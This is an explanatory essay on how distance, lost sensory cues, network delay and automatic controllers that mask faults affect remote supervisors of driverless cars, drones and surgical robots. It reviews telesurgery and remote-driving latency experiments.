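# Remote supervision of unmanned vehicles and surgical robots: how distance affects a supervisor's ability to notice failing control

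## What a remote supervisor does and how control can be brittle

In remote supervision, a person watches over or assists a machine from a place where they cannot perceive its surroundings directly. Operators in call-centre rooms do this for driverless taxis, as do ground crews for unmanned aircraft. Surgeons who move instruments inside a patient from a console do something close to it. All of them should step in when the machine's control fails, but distance can make this harder. An operator at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, once told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow in the video feed but had already turned red on the street. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) attributes this account to Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who now studies robotics at George Mason University.

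Remote supervision is a form of what engineers call supervisory control. In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the record of a workshop talk, Cummings defines this as a person trying to carry out a task with a computer between them and the task, whereas under manual control the person acts on the task directly. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles, which *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists in their usual order. The supervisor plans a course of action before the automation starts, teaches the computer how to carry it out, monitors it, intervenes to adjust or correct it, and learns from the outcome for the next plan. For a drone flight, that might mean plotting a route, entering it, watching the aircraft fly it, taking over if it drifts, and plotting the next route differently.

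Monitoring and intervening are the roles that matter when control is failing, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Most studies test how well people intervene. For example, a participant steers a car between cones over a delayed video link, knowing from the start that the steering is their job, so they don't have to notice that control is failing. These studies therefore provide less evidence than they seem to about whether a supervisor would have noticed the problem.

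How much a supervisor has to monitor depends on how much the designers have automated. Chen and colleagues reproduce a widely used scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5 the computer acts once the person approves, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person as necessary. At level 9 it informs the person only if its program selects that option, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. They warn that at the top of the scale the supervisor's work is reduced to a vigilance task, which leads to complacency. Cummings complained in her workshop talk that engineering students take these numbers too literally, even though one mission can run different functions at different levels.

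### Driving, assisting, monitoring and operating

*Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* (Yoshida) reports the definitions of SAE International, the engineering body whose terms the car industry uses. A remote driver operates the vehicle's brakes, accelerator and steering without sitting at its controls. A remote assistant guides an automated driving system that cannot work out what to do, but the system still does the driving. Remote monitoring means continuously watching one or more vehicles to notice trouble. *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (Nick, Käppler and Deml) uses "teleoperation" for all of these activities, while *When Stopping Fails* (2026) uses it only for direct driving.

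Assistance usually begins with a message from the vehicle. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a prototype workplace in which the operator's screen shows a message that the detected situation is unclear. The operator accepts the task and opens the details, which brings up the camera images and a map. The operator then confirms in a menu that the vehicle can proceed and checks a list of preconditions, and the system closes and logs the task.

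Nobody in that sequence was watching the car before the message arrived. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. About 70 are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars if the whole fleet were out at once. Continuous monitoring looks impossible at that ratio. Jing Feng of North Carolina State University said in an interview with the university (2026) that remote operators monitor two vehicles very well but get significantly worse with four. Cruise, which competed with Waymo in San Francisco in 2023, had the same design. Its staff in Arizona intervened only when a car's computer sent a request, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). In Sheridan's terms, both companies relied on people to intervene and left most of the monitoring to the software.

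Some companies mix the categories. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office's 2026 inquiry into seven American companies. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman questions whether assistance is as far from driving as the definitions suggest, because assistants may judge the colour of a traffic light or whether a shape on the road is a person. He argues that what matters is whether the operator's decision can hurt somebody, with or without a steering wheel. That seems right about safety, but the categories still describe differences in what operators see and when they start looking, which determine the failures they have a chance to catch.

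In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console, usually in the same room as the patient. In telesurgery, the console is at another site and connected by a network. Surgeons lose direct touch even when the console is in the same room. In open surgery they feel the tissue with their fingers, and in ordinary keyhole surgery they feel a muted version of the same forces through a rigid instrument. A console has no mechanical link between the hand and the instrument tip, so the surgeon has to judge by eye how hard a thread is pulling unless the system measures the force at the tip and reproduces it at the handles. Some recent systems offer this force feedback in part. A surgeon in the same room as the patient can still hear the room, talk to the assistant at the bedside, and walk over to the patient in a few seconds.

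Whether robotic surgery counts as supervision depends on the definition. A computer relays the surgeon's commands to the instruments, but Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, called even the most advanced robotic surgery "just teleoperation" because the doctor remains in direct control throughout. She attributed this to sensors too immature for a machine to correct its own errors inside a body. Research robots have since performed single steps such as suturing by themselves, though her description still fits ordinary practice. A surgeon at a console therefore mostly watches for faults in the equipment, while a robotaxi's supervisor also has to watch for poor driving decisions by the vehicle.

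### Brittle control

Control is brittle when it works well in the conditions it was designed for but fails abruptly, with little visible warning, just outside them. In a workshop talk, Cummings described how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can lead a computer-vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign. A human driver would still recognize it as a stop sign.

A hypothetical surgical example, based on how cable-driven instruments work, is a snapped cable. Motors at the base of the instrument move the tip through cables that run down the shaft, and the controller calculates the tip's position from sensors at the motors. This is accurate as long as the cables are taut. If one snaps, the motor still turns by the right amount and its sensor still gives the expected reading, but the tip no longer follows. Unless the designers included a separate check, no alarm sounds, and the surgeon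 can notice the failure only by seeing that the instrument on the screen has stopped matching their hand.

According to Cummings, automated control can be brittle because an optimisation algorithm can account only for the quantifiable variables that its designers identified in advance as critical. Nobody can list every such variable in a setting affected by weather or an enemy. In her example, a route planner finds the quickest path from the data it has, but the path may be useless if those data omit an accident that has blocked the road. On the screen, that route looks as complete as a good one. Systems that learn from labelled examples have a related weakness, because they may not recognise something slightly different from those examples.

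From this she derives a division of labour. She takes three kinds of behaviour from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen and adds a fourth:

| Behaviour | Example from flying | Cummings's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
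| Knowledge | Choosing to ditch in the Hudson River after losing thrust in 2009 | Automation can organise and filter data for the person |
| Expertise | Judgement gained by handling many different failures | Human reasoning is superior, with automation as a teammate |

Tasks further down the table involve more uncertainty and so depend more on people. A skill can also be hard to automate if the sensors are poor, which is why she thought in 2014 that a driverless car would struggle with a traffic officer's gestures. Some of her technical judgements are now dated, as Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week. Yet all seven companies in the Markey inquiry still employ people to help when the software cannot resolve a scene, much as one would expect from her account.

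Cummings assigns uncertain, unusual cases to people, but she also cites research showing that people struggle to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. If unusual cases are rare, the supervisor has to wait for them, and people are bad at staying attentive while they wait. She proposes keeping the person involved. In one experiment, a single operator ran several robots in a search task, and letting the operator coach the automation improved results by up to 50 percent over leaving it alone. This is encouraging for collaboration, but the experiment measured search performance, not whether the operator noticed a fault.

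Brittle control fails under particular conditions, whereas control that is merely unreliable fails at random. Suppose one controller mishandles a random one in every thousand junctions, while another mishandles only junctions with temporary signals, which also make up one in a thousand, and gets every one of them wrong. Their average failure rates are identical. The first controller's supervisor sees occasional errors in many places and learns to expect them, but the second's may see months of flawless driving and then repeated failures on the day roadworks open. A good record is therefore weak evidence that the second controller is reliable, unless the supervisor knows which conditions the record covers.

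Failures also differ in whether the machine warns its supervisor. Even after a warning, the supervisor must still work out what is wrong and respond. In 2009, ice in the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 produced false readings. The autopilot switched off with a warning, but the aircraft still crashed, even though the crew were in the cockpit. Cummings attributes the crash to the pilots lacking the knowledge to cope with the uncertainty.

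In a silent failure, the automation neither recognises nor reports the fault. Remote assistance is especially vulnerable to this when the software must detect its own trouble before it can request help. The test vehicle in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) passes control to a remote driver when its perception software becomes too uncertain. This doesn't help if the software misreads a taped sign with high confidence. Reported and silent failures can also occur together. When a Cruise car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, it sent a crash alert to its remote centre but, as Koopman recounts, it had misclassified the crash and began to pull over without waiting for an answer. The staff were not alerted to the misclassification.

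### What distance takes away

Distance can deprive a supervisor of three things, together or separately. The first is timely information and control, because video arrives late and commands based on it take effect later still. The second is sensory information, because a video link does not convey the feel of forces or motion and often carries no sound. The third is presence, the sense of being there and having something at stake. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) draws part of this distinction by naming physical disconnection as a main source of difficulty in remote driving and network delay as something that makes it worse.

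Each of these losses can occur alone. A surgeon at a console in the operating theatre lacks touch but has almost no delay. An experimenter can delay the video in a simulator that still moves, sounds and feels like a car, so the driver loses little besides timely information. An operator with a fast, detailed feed may still feel no sense of presence in the car if it is the fortieth request of the shift. A remedy for one loss may therefore not fix the others. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* describes a driving station with headphones, a moving seat platform and vibration from the vehicle. These restore some of the missing sensations, but the signals still have to cross a 5G network, so the delay remains.

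Delay builds up around a loop. The vehicle's camera captures a frame, a computer compresses it, and the network carries it to the operator's station, where another computer unpacks it and a screen displays it. The screen adds delay too, because the monitors in that station show 60 pictures a second, or one every 17 milliseconds. The operator then has to see, understand, decide and move. The network carries the command back, the vehicle's computer processes it, and the brakes or wheels respond. The operator sees the result only after new video has travelled from the camera to the screen.

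The person is often the slowest part of remote supervision. Cummings puts the lag between nerve and muscle alone at about half a second. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) counts reorientation as well as reaction time among the delays of remote control, and for remote assistance these can be much longer than the network delay. Nick and colleagues had 18 people solve recorded traffic scenes with three input methods, and the average time from accepting a request to submitting an answer ranged from 28 to 36 seconds. The participants were new to a prototype, so trained staff may well be quicker. Still, an answer that takes several seconds has much more time to become wrong than a picture that lags by a quarter of a second, which can show a red light as yellow only for that long.

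Remote drivers can make wrong decisions as well as react too slowly. In the remote-driving trials of *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a safety driver sat in the car and took over when necessary. Traffic lights turning red accounted for 7.65 percent of the takeovers. The remote driver had made a wrong decision in 71.4 percent of those cases and had reacted late, slowly or not at all in the rest. These percentages are consistent with as few as 14 incidents, so they show little more than that both kinds of error occur.

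Published delay figures cover different stretches of the loop:

- One-way delay is the time from vehicle to operator or from operator to vehicle. Measuring it requires synchronised clocks at both ends.
- Round-trip delay covers both directions, and one clock is enough. It may or may not include the person's reaction, so a careful study says which.
- Camera-to-screen delay includes capture, compression and display as well as the network. A simple way to measure it is to put a running clock in front of the vehicle's camera, photograph that clock and the operator's screen together, and subtract.

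Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Motional, another company in the Markey inquiry, reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 in the other direction, probably because video contains much more data than a command. Its round trip therefore takes about 380 milliseconds, excluding the operator's reaction time. Quoting only the 80 milliseconds would understate the video delay by a factor of nearly four. Delays can also rise well above their typical values. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds one way, with a worst case of 500. Many experiments report only the delay they added, which leaves out any delay already in the equipment. If the equipment already had 100 milliseconds and the experimenter added 300, the participants worked with 400.

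If all goes well, the loop gives the supervisor situation awareness, which means that they perceive what is happening, understand it, and anticipate what comes next. These parts can fail separately. An operator may see a stationary car ahead without realising that it is parked, or realise this but not foresee that its door will open. Researchers often test situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking questions about the scene. Telepresence is the feeling of being at the remote place, and they usually measure it with a questionnaire afterwards. A supervisor can have either one without the other. For example, a pilot reading plain instruments can understand an aircraft's state very well without feeling aboard it. Somebody wearing a headset can feel entirely present in a car and still miss that its steering has begun to drift.

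## Theory of how distance hides a failing controller

A supervisor can see steering drift, but an automatic controller sometimes corrects for a fault so well that nothing drifts until the controller reaches its limit. This can hide a fault from a supervisor in the cockpit as easily as from a remote one. Distance adds to the problem because a remote supervisor lacks some sensory cues, which makes a fault harder to notice, and delay makes it harder to correct.

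### Masking

Suppose a tank springs a slow leak while a controller keeps its level constant by opening the inlet valve. The level gauge stays steady as the leak grows. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure this way until the trend is beyond control. She concluded that automatic equipment should also watch for unusual movements in the variables, and should fail obviously, because a gradual decline is hard for a person to spot.

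Bainbridge did not think that telling operators to watch more closely would help, because of the same limit on sustained attention that Cummings cites. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions one by one, because it decides faster and uses more variables than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and with a masked fault they do until very late.

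In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) described a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, which left the crew too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

In another of his cases, from a captain's report of 1987, the autopilot was hiding an imbalance caused by a fuel leak. The second officer was feeding all three engines from one tank when he noticed the level dropping in a different tank. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot, and the aircraft tended to roll. The second officer returned and reported fuel streaming over the wing.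 A crew on the ground could have read the same fuel gauge, but they would have needed a camera pointing at the wing to see the leak, and would have seen the turned wheel only if their own controls or displays reproduced it.

Norman blames too little feedback from the automation, rather than too much automation. Both crews could have seen the evidence, since an autopilot turns the same wheel that the pilots use, but nothing drew their attention to it. He asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the crew would have started looking for a reason.

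People don't always speak up, though, as another of Norman's cases shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not notice, because the captain rarely answered him anyway. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other pilot needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. So the protection in Norman's thought experiment comes from continual conversation, and a silent human pilot can mask a failure too.

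These cases show convincingly how masking works, but not how common it is. Norman chose them to illustrate his argument, and flights on which a crew spotted the extra correction early go unreported. A later review, *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30*, found that the problems Bainbridge described had persisted despite large improvements in the technology, but it also relied on published cases and acknowledged that this makes it hard to establish how common the problems are.

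The 747 fits a pattern called decompensation, which Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes as a system exhausting its capacity to adapt while the challenges to it mount. The remaining capacity is therefore the quantity to watch. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) defines saturation as how much of its room for manoeuvre a system has used on current events, which leaves less for later ones. Woods writes mainly about organisations such as hospitals, but avoiding saturation is also a basic aim of control engineering, so the idea applies easily to a single steering controller.

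A made-up example shows how much warning a supervisor could get. A fault pushes a driverless car sideways, and the push grows steadily. To cancel it, the controller uses another 2 percent of its control authority (the full range of correction it can make) each second, starting from zero, so it reaches its limit at 50 seconds. Until then it cancels the push exactly and the car's path looks perfect. At 60 seconds it would need 120 percent, so a sixth of the push goes uncorrected and the car leaves its line.

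A supervisor who can sense the controller's effort, and who becomes suspicious when it reaches 40 percent, notices after 20 seconds and has 30 seconds of warning, while a supervisor who sees only the path has no warning.

The example assumes that the push grows evenly and that the controller cancels it completely. Real controllers often leave a small error that grows with the disturbance, so an attentive person might get some warning from the path. Effort is also noisier in practice than in the example. On a windy day a healthy car might reach 40 percent several times an hour, and a supervisor who raised the threshold to 80 percent to avoid false alarms would have only 10 seconds left.

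Masking can also make the takeover dangerous. If the supervisor switches off the automation at 20 seconds with their own wheel centred, the correction disappears and the whole push suddenly acts on the car. Even though they noticed the fault in time, they may swerve unless they know which way the controller was steering and how hard.

Masking helps explain why brittle control fails with so little visible warning, because a fault can build up gradually while performance collapses suddenly. It doesn't explain every brittle failure, since a vision system can misread a taped stop sign without working any harder than usual, and a gauge of its effort would show nothing unusual. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes this danger as automation that cannot determine whether its model of the world matches the actual world. Actions that fit the model may then cause harm. The supervisor needs an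 independent view of the scene to catch such a failure.

Bainbridge wanted automatic equipment to fail obviously, while Woods wants systems to have "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch beyond their usual limits when something surprising happens. These aims seem opposed when a system is near its limits, but a controller could probably satisfy both by continuing to work while showing how little margin it had left.

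### Missing senses

Someone on site may sense how hard a controller is working without an instrument, from a change in engine noise, a vibration in the seat or a wheel that sits off centre. Norman takes an example from Shoshana Zuboff's study of a modern paper mill, where operators used to walk the floor and could smell, hear and feel the process. After automation they sat above the floor in a soundproof, air-conditioned glass room, and their meters did not give them the same information. They were only a few metres from the machines, so physical distance did not cause the loss.

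Standard results on how people combine cues and detect signals give a rough idea of what such a loss could cost. Each sense gives a noisy estimate of how far the machine has departed from normal. If the errors are independent and the person weights each cue by its reliability, the noise in the combined estimate, σ, follows from the noise in each cue, σᵢ:

1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ²

*d′* ("d prime") measures how well the person can tell a fault from normal running. It is the size of the fault's signal divided by the noise. Suppose a fault produces a signal of 2 in each of vision, sound and motion, and each sense has noise of 2. With all three, the combined noise is 2/√3, or about 1.15, so *d′* is about 1.73. With vision alone, *d′* is 1.

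How many faults the person catches also depends on how readily they raise the alarm. Suppose they accept false alarms 5 percent of the time when nothing is wrong. If the noise is normally distributed, they must set their threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the fault-free average. The chance of catching a fault is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *d′* − 1.645. This is about 53 percent with three senses and 26 percent with vision alone, so losing the other two senses cuts the detection rate roughly in half.

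These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and depend on the assumptions. The table shows how they change when two of those assumptions vary and the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent.

| Hypothetical case | *d′* | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three senses with independent errors | 1.73 | 53% |
| Three senses with errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.22 | 34% |
| Vision alone | 1.00 | 26% |
| Masked fault, three senses weighted equally | 1.15 | 31% |
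| Masked fault, vision alone | 0 | 5% |

Being on site helps less when errors in the different senses are correlated. If a rough road shakes the picture and the seat together, the supervisor learns little from the seat that the picture didn't already show. The advantage would also be small if vision were much more precise than the other senses.

In the masked cases, the fault doesn't change the path, so vision gives no sign of it, but sound and motion still do. The on-site supervisor, who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect, gives all three senses equal weight and catches 31 percent of these faults. The remote supervisor catches 5 percent, which is the same as their false-alarm rate. Masking and the loss of sound and motion could therefore do much more harm together than either does alone.

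A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is also generous. A supervisor who made one judgement a minute would raise three false alarms an hour, and would probably start to require stronger evidence before raising one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a supervisor using three senses catches about 9 percent of faults on a single look, and one using vision alone catches about 2 percent. The ratio between the two is nearly five, compared with about two at the 5 percent rate. Repeated looks would raise both totals if the fault lasted.

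The model also assumes that the supervisor is paying attention, which is doubtful for anyone dividing their time among several vehicles. It therefore probably understates the value of sound and motion, since someone looking elsewhere can still notice a bang or a lurch. In a later essay on cars, Norman argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because its supervisors come to expect it to do its job. On the other hand, a remote station can show things that nobody on site can sense, such as exactly how hard a motor is working. Noticing a failure depends on the information that reaches the supervisor, so a well-instrumented remote station could in principle work better than a seat in the vehicle.

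### Delay

Once a supervisor has noticed a fault and taken over, delay becomes the main difficulty. For example, when a driver corrects a car that wanders from side to side, a correction helps if it arrives while the car is still off to the same side. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the car further out, because the car has already swung to the other side.

McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, describe this with the crossover model. They found that people adapt to the vehicle they are controlling. The person's behaviour differs from one vehicle to another, but the combination of person and vehicle keeps roughly the same form:

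Y_p Y_c = ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here Y_p stands for the person and Y_c for the vehicle, ω is the frequency of the wandering in radians per second, and τ is the total effective delay. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is roughly the highest frequency of wandering that the person can correct. Corrections cancel most of the error well below ω_c but have little effect well above it.

The formula gives a limit on stable control. Half a cycle of lag is π radians. The 1/(jω) term, which represents corrections accumulating over time, always uses up half of that, or π/2. The delay uses up another ωτ. What remains at the crossover frequency is the phase margin:

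phase margin = π/2 − ω_c τ

When the margin reaches zero, the wandering no longer dies away. The highest crossover frequency at which control can remain stable is therefore π/(2τ).

The delay τ covers the whole loop, including the person. In McRuer and Krendel's example, one pilot's effective delay ranged from 0.07 to 0.43 seconds depending on the vehicle, and was longer when the pilot had to anticipate more. They estimated these delays by sliding recorded traces over one another until they looked aligned, so the values are approximate.

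Suppose a driver in the car has an effective delay of 0.3 seconds. The limit is about 5.2 radians per second, or one swing every 1.2 seconds. If a remote link adds a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds, τ doubles to 0.6 seconds and the limit halves to 2.6 radians per second, or one swing every 2.4 seconds.

Nobody would want to drive at that limit. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the trade-off: the operator wants a high gain, meaning strong corrections, in order to remove errors quickly, but too high a gain makes the loop unstable. A remote driver can keep the old phase margin by correcting more gently, but then errors last longer. McRuer and Krendel give a handy approximation for disturbances that are slow compared with the crossover frequency:

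mean squared error ÷ mean squared disturbance ≈ (1/3)(ω_i/ω_c)²

where ω_i is the highest frequency in the disturbance. If a doubled delay forces the driver to halve ω_c, the mean squared error quadruples and the typical error doubles.

This model describes an attentive person who continuously responds to an error they can already see. A driver who can see a bend coming steers before any error appears, so delay should do less harm on a clear road than the formula implies. The model also doesn't apply in the same way to remote assistance, where the fast corrections never cross the network.

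The supervisor may also be badly prepared to take over. Bainbridge notes that manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overshoot and make the process oscillate. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor summoned in an emergency doesn't get that chance. An out-of-practice operator also can't easily tell whether a bad response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. A delayed link makes this even harder, because the operator may start another correction before seeing the result of the last one.

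People often respond to long delays by giving up continuous control. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) inserted a delay between the part of a manipulator that the operator moved and the remote part that followed it. Most operators spontaneously began to make a movement, then stop and wait to see the result before making another. Each movement is "open-loop", meaning that the operator doesn't adjust it along the way. This strategy is sensible under the crossover model because waiting removes the cause of the oscillation, which is reacting to an error that the operator has already corrected.

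But moving and waiting takes time. Ferrell found that completion time depended on the length of the sequences of open-loop movements, and that he could predict it accurately from measurements made without delay. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) had reported similar results from an earlier experiment. For example, a task that takes 10 seconds without delay and requires six two-second waits should take about 22 seconds. Harder positioning tasks need more movements and therefore more waits. The strategy isn't necessary at every delay. In one path-following experiment, reported in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014), people adopted it only when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds.

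Waiting works only if nothing important happens in the meantime. A surgeon can often hold an instrument still for a second, but a moving car keeps going, and the extra distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the round-trip delay. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car travels 4.2 metres during a 0.3-second delay and 6.9 metres during a 0.5-second delay.

This adds to the ordinary stopping distance. Suppose the driver takes one second to react and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a plausible rate on a dry road. A driver in the car stops in about 27.7 metres, while a remote driver with a 0.5-second round-trip delay needs 34.6. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the driver in the car stops just short, but the remotely driven car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. Driving slowly reduces the problem. At 10 miles per hour, the limit Tesla reported for its remote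 drivers, half a second of delay adds only 2.2 metres.

### Predictions and what could refute them

The percentages in these examples are invented, so no experiment can confirm them. But experiments can test the theory's predictions about which loss should harm which part of the supervisor's work.

Delay should mainly harm a supervisor's ability to intervene. In the example of the car with a growing sideways push, a half-second delay between camera and screen shortens the warning from 30 seconds to 29.5. This hardly affects noticing the fault, but the same delay makes steering much harder. An experimenter could test this by asking people to watch a vehicle without driving it and varying only the delay. The prediction would be wrong if an extra half-second made people miss many more slow faults at the same false-alarm rate, or delayed their noticing by much more than half a second.

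The prediction is weaker for fast faults. If the push used up 50 percent of control authority per second, a supervisor who became suspicious at 40 percent would have 1.2 seconds of warning, and a half-second delay would use up much of that time. The prediction is also weaker for people who are already driving, since they may blame the link for an error caused by a fault. A study that found poor fault detection among delayed remote drivers would therefore not show whether the prediction holds unless it also tested people who only watched.

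Losing touch, sound and motion should mainly harm a supervisor's ability to detect faults, especially those that are hard to see in the picture. If an experimenter removed these cues without adding delay, and people still caught as many hard-to-see faults with no more false alarms, that would be evidence against the cue-combination account, at least for the cues tested. Good steering without the cues would not refute it. In surgery, losing touch may also substantially harm control, because the feel of a thread guides the hand that pulls it. Whitney (1968), in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, observed that remote manipulation is usually difficult even when the operator is close to the work, partly because there is so little feedback.

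Masking should delay detection even for people on site with all their senses. A fair test would give them the same growing fault with and without a controller that compensates for it. If they noticed the fault equally early in both cases, masking would matter less than Bainbridge and Norman supposed. If masking does delay detection, a display of the controller's remaining authority should help both remote and on-site supervisors. Norman's fuel leak gives some reason to doubt this, because the turned wheel already showed the controller's effort and the pilots overlooked it until the second officer spoke up. If a clear gauge made no difference in an experiment, the problem would probably be the supervisor's attention, which more information on the screen would not fix.

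## Experiments on delay and picture quality

Experiments broadly support the crossover model's prediction that delay makes a remote machine harder to control, but published limits on acceptable delay vary. For surgery alone, they range from 100 milliseconds to about 2 seconds. Much of the variation arises because researchers defined delay and harm differently.

### Surgery

Korte and colleagues tested delays of 0 to 2.5 seconds, the longest range in these experiments, by having participants guide a robotic arm along a set path. In early trials, people coped with long delays by moving and then pausing, as Ferrell's operators had done. To prevent this, the researchers imposed a pace and a 90-second time limit. Tracking error then kept growing at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish in time. Korte and colleagues put the threshold at 1.5 to 2 seconds. But completion time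 and error generally rose with delay throughout, so delay did harm well below this threshold, which marks the point where people changed their strategy.

In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014), Xu and colleagues had sixteen medical students dissect simulated tissue and drive a needle on the dV-Trainer, a simulator for robotic surgery. The delay varied from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds in steps of 100, in random order, and the students did not know which delay they had. Completion time, instrument movement and errors all increased gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve closely fitted the average times and movements, with R² above 0.98.

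A curve like this has no natural cut-off. In a simple exponential, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay multiplies the completion time by the same factor, whatever the starting delay. The study's limits therefore depend heavily on the students' opinions. All the students judged delays of up to 300 milliseconds safe, between 66 and 75 percent accepted 400 to 500, and fewer than 20 percent accepted 800 or more. Medical students have little experience of what is safe for a patient, so these figures are better evidence of how manageable the delay felt than of whether it was safe.

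Organs move with breathing and the heartbeat, but earlier experiments had mostly used targets that stayed still. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, put their tasks on a platform that moved sideways 12 times a minute with an amplitude of 1 centimetre. If the platform swung smoothly 1 centimetre to each side, its top speed was about 13 millimetres per second. At that speed, the target would move 1.3 millimetres before a picture delayed by 100 milliseconds appeared, and 3.8 millimetres with a delay of 300 milliseconds.

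In the hardest task, the 34 participants picked up rings with one instrument, passed them to the other and placed them on rods. This typically took 40.7 seconds without delay, 47.0 with a delay of 70 milliseconds, 51.2 with 100 and 58.7 with 150. The number of faults rose steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

Nankaku and colleagues concluded that delays of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable, partly because task times did not differ significantly between 70 and 100 milliseconds. But that 30-millisecond step was the least likely to show a difference, because all the others were at least 50 milliseconds. The ring task was 26 percent slower at 100 milliseconds than with no delay. All participants also experienced the delays in increasing order, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

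Their results don't support the abstract's claim that experienced surgeons with more than 100 milliseconds of delay could outperform less experienced ones without it. The study had only five surgeons with experience of robotic surgery. With a 100-millisecond delay, these five took about as long as novices without delay. They took longer on every task than surgeons who had done only ordinary keyhole surgery and had no delay, although the difference was significant on just one task.

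Two studies used real tissue and found longer delays acceptable. In *Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery*, Wang, Ai and colleagues report 108 operations on pigs in Sanya by surgeons 3,000 kilometres away in Beijing. The total delay, from the surgeon's hand movement to its appearance on the screen, was about 170 milliseconds. For some tasks, the researchers raised it to 270 or 320 milliseconds.

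Six experienced surgeons completed all the set tasks at each delay, including removing part of a kidney. On a scale from 0 to 20, their average rating of time pressure rose from 1.8 at 170 milliseconds to 3.2 at 320, and their average rating of effort rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Four other ratings of workload and performance did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues call 320 milliseconds the upper acceptable limit, but they chose not to test longer delays, so they did not find a point at which surgery failed. They also did not follow the animals afterwards, so they could not have seen late complications.

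Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, obtained an even more favourable result. Surgeons at two American universities 681 miles apart carried out 12 gallbladder removals and 14 bowel dissections on cadavers at the other site. The robot contributed 50 milliseconds of delay and the fibre-optic link 28. The researchers added up to 300 more to imitate a satellite link, for a total of 78 to 378. As the delay increased, a senior surgeon's ratings of the operations did not fall, the operating surgeons did not report more workload, and the bowel dissections got faster.

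Delay can hardly have caused that improvement. Practice is a more likely explanation if the surgeons worked with the longer delays later, and it could also have hidden any harm from delay in the ratings. Twenty-six operations are too few to rule out an increase in rare injuries. The researchers do not attribute the one bile duct injury to surgical error because the cadaver was poorly preserved. Cadavers also don't bleed, so nobody had to find and close a bleeding vessel while watching a delayed picture. Both this team and Wang's include employees of companies that sell the equipment.

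The simulator and pig studies tested tolerable delay, contrary to Bartlett's claim in a University of Illinois Chicago article that nobody had run real experiments on it. None of these studies found that surgery suddenly becomes unsafe at 150 milliseconds, which supports his view that this often-quoted limit is conjecture.

### Remote driving

*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises a 2019 driving-simulator experiment in which Neumeier and colleagues compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. The 150-millisecond delay made no significant difference. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse in complex tasks such as steering around pylons, but they often coped with simple or slow tasks.

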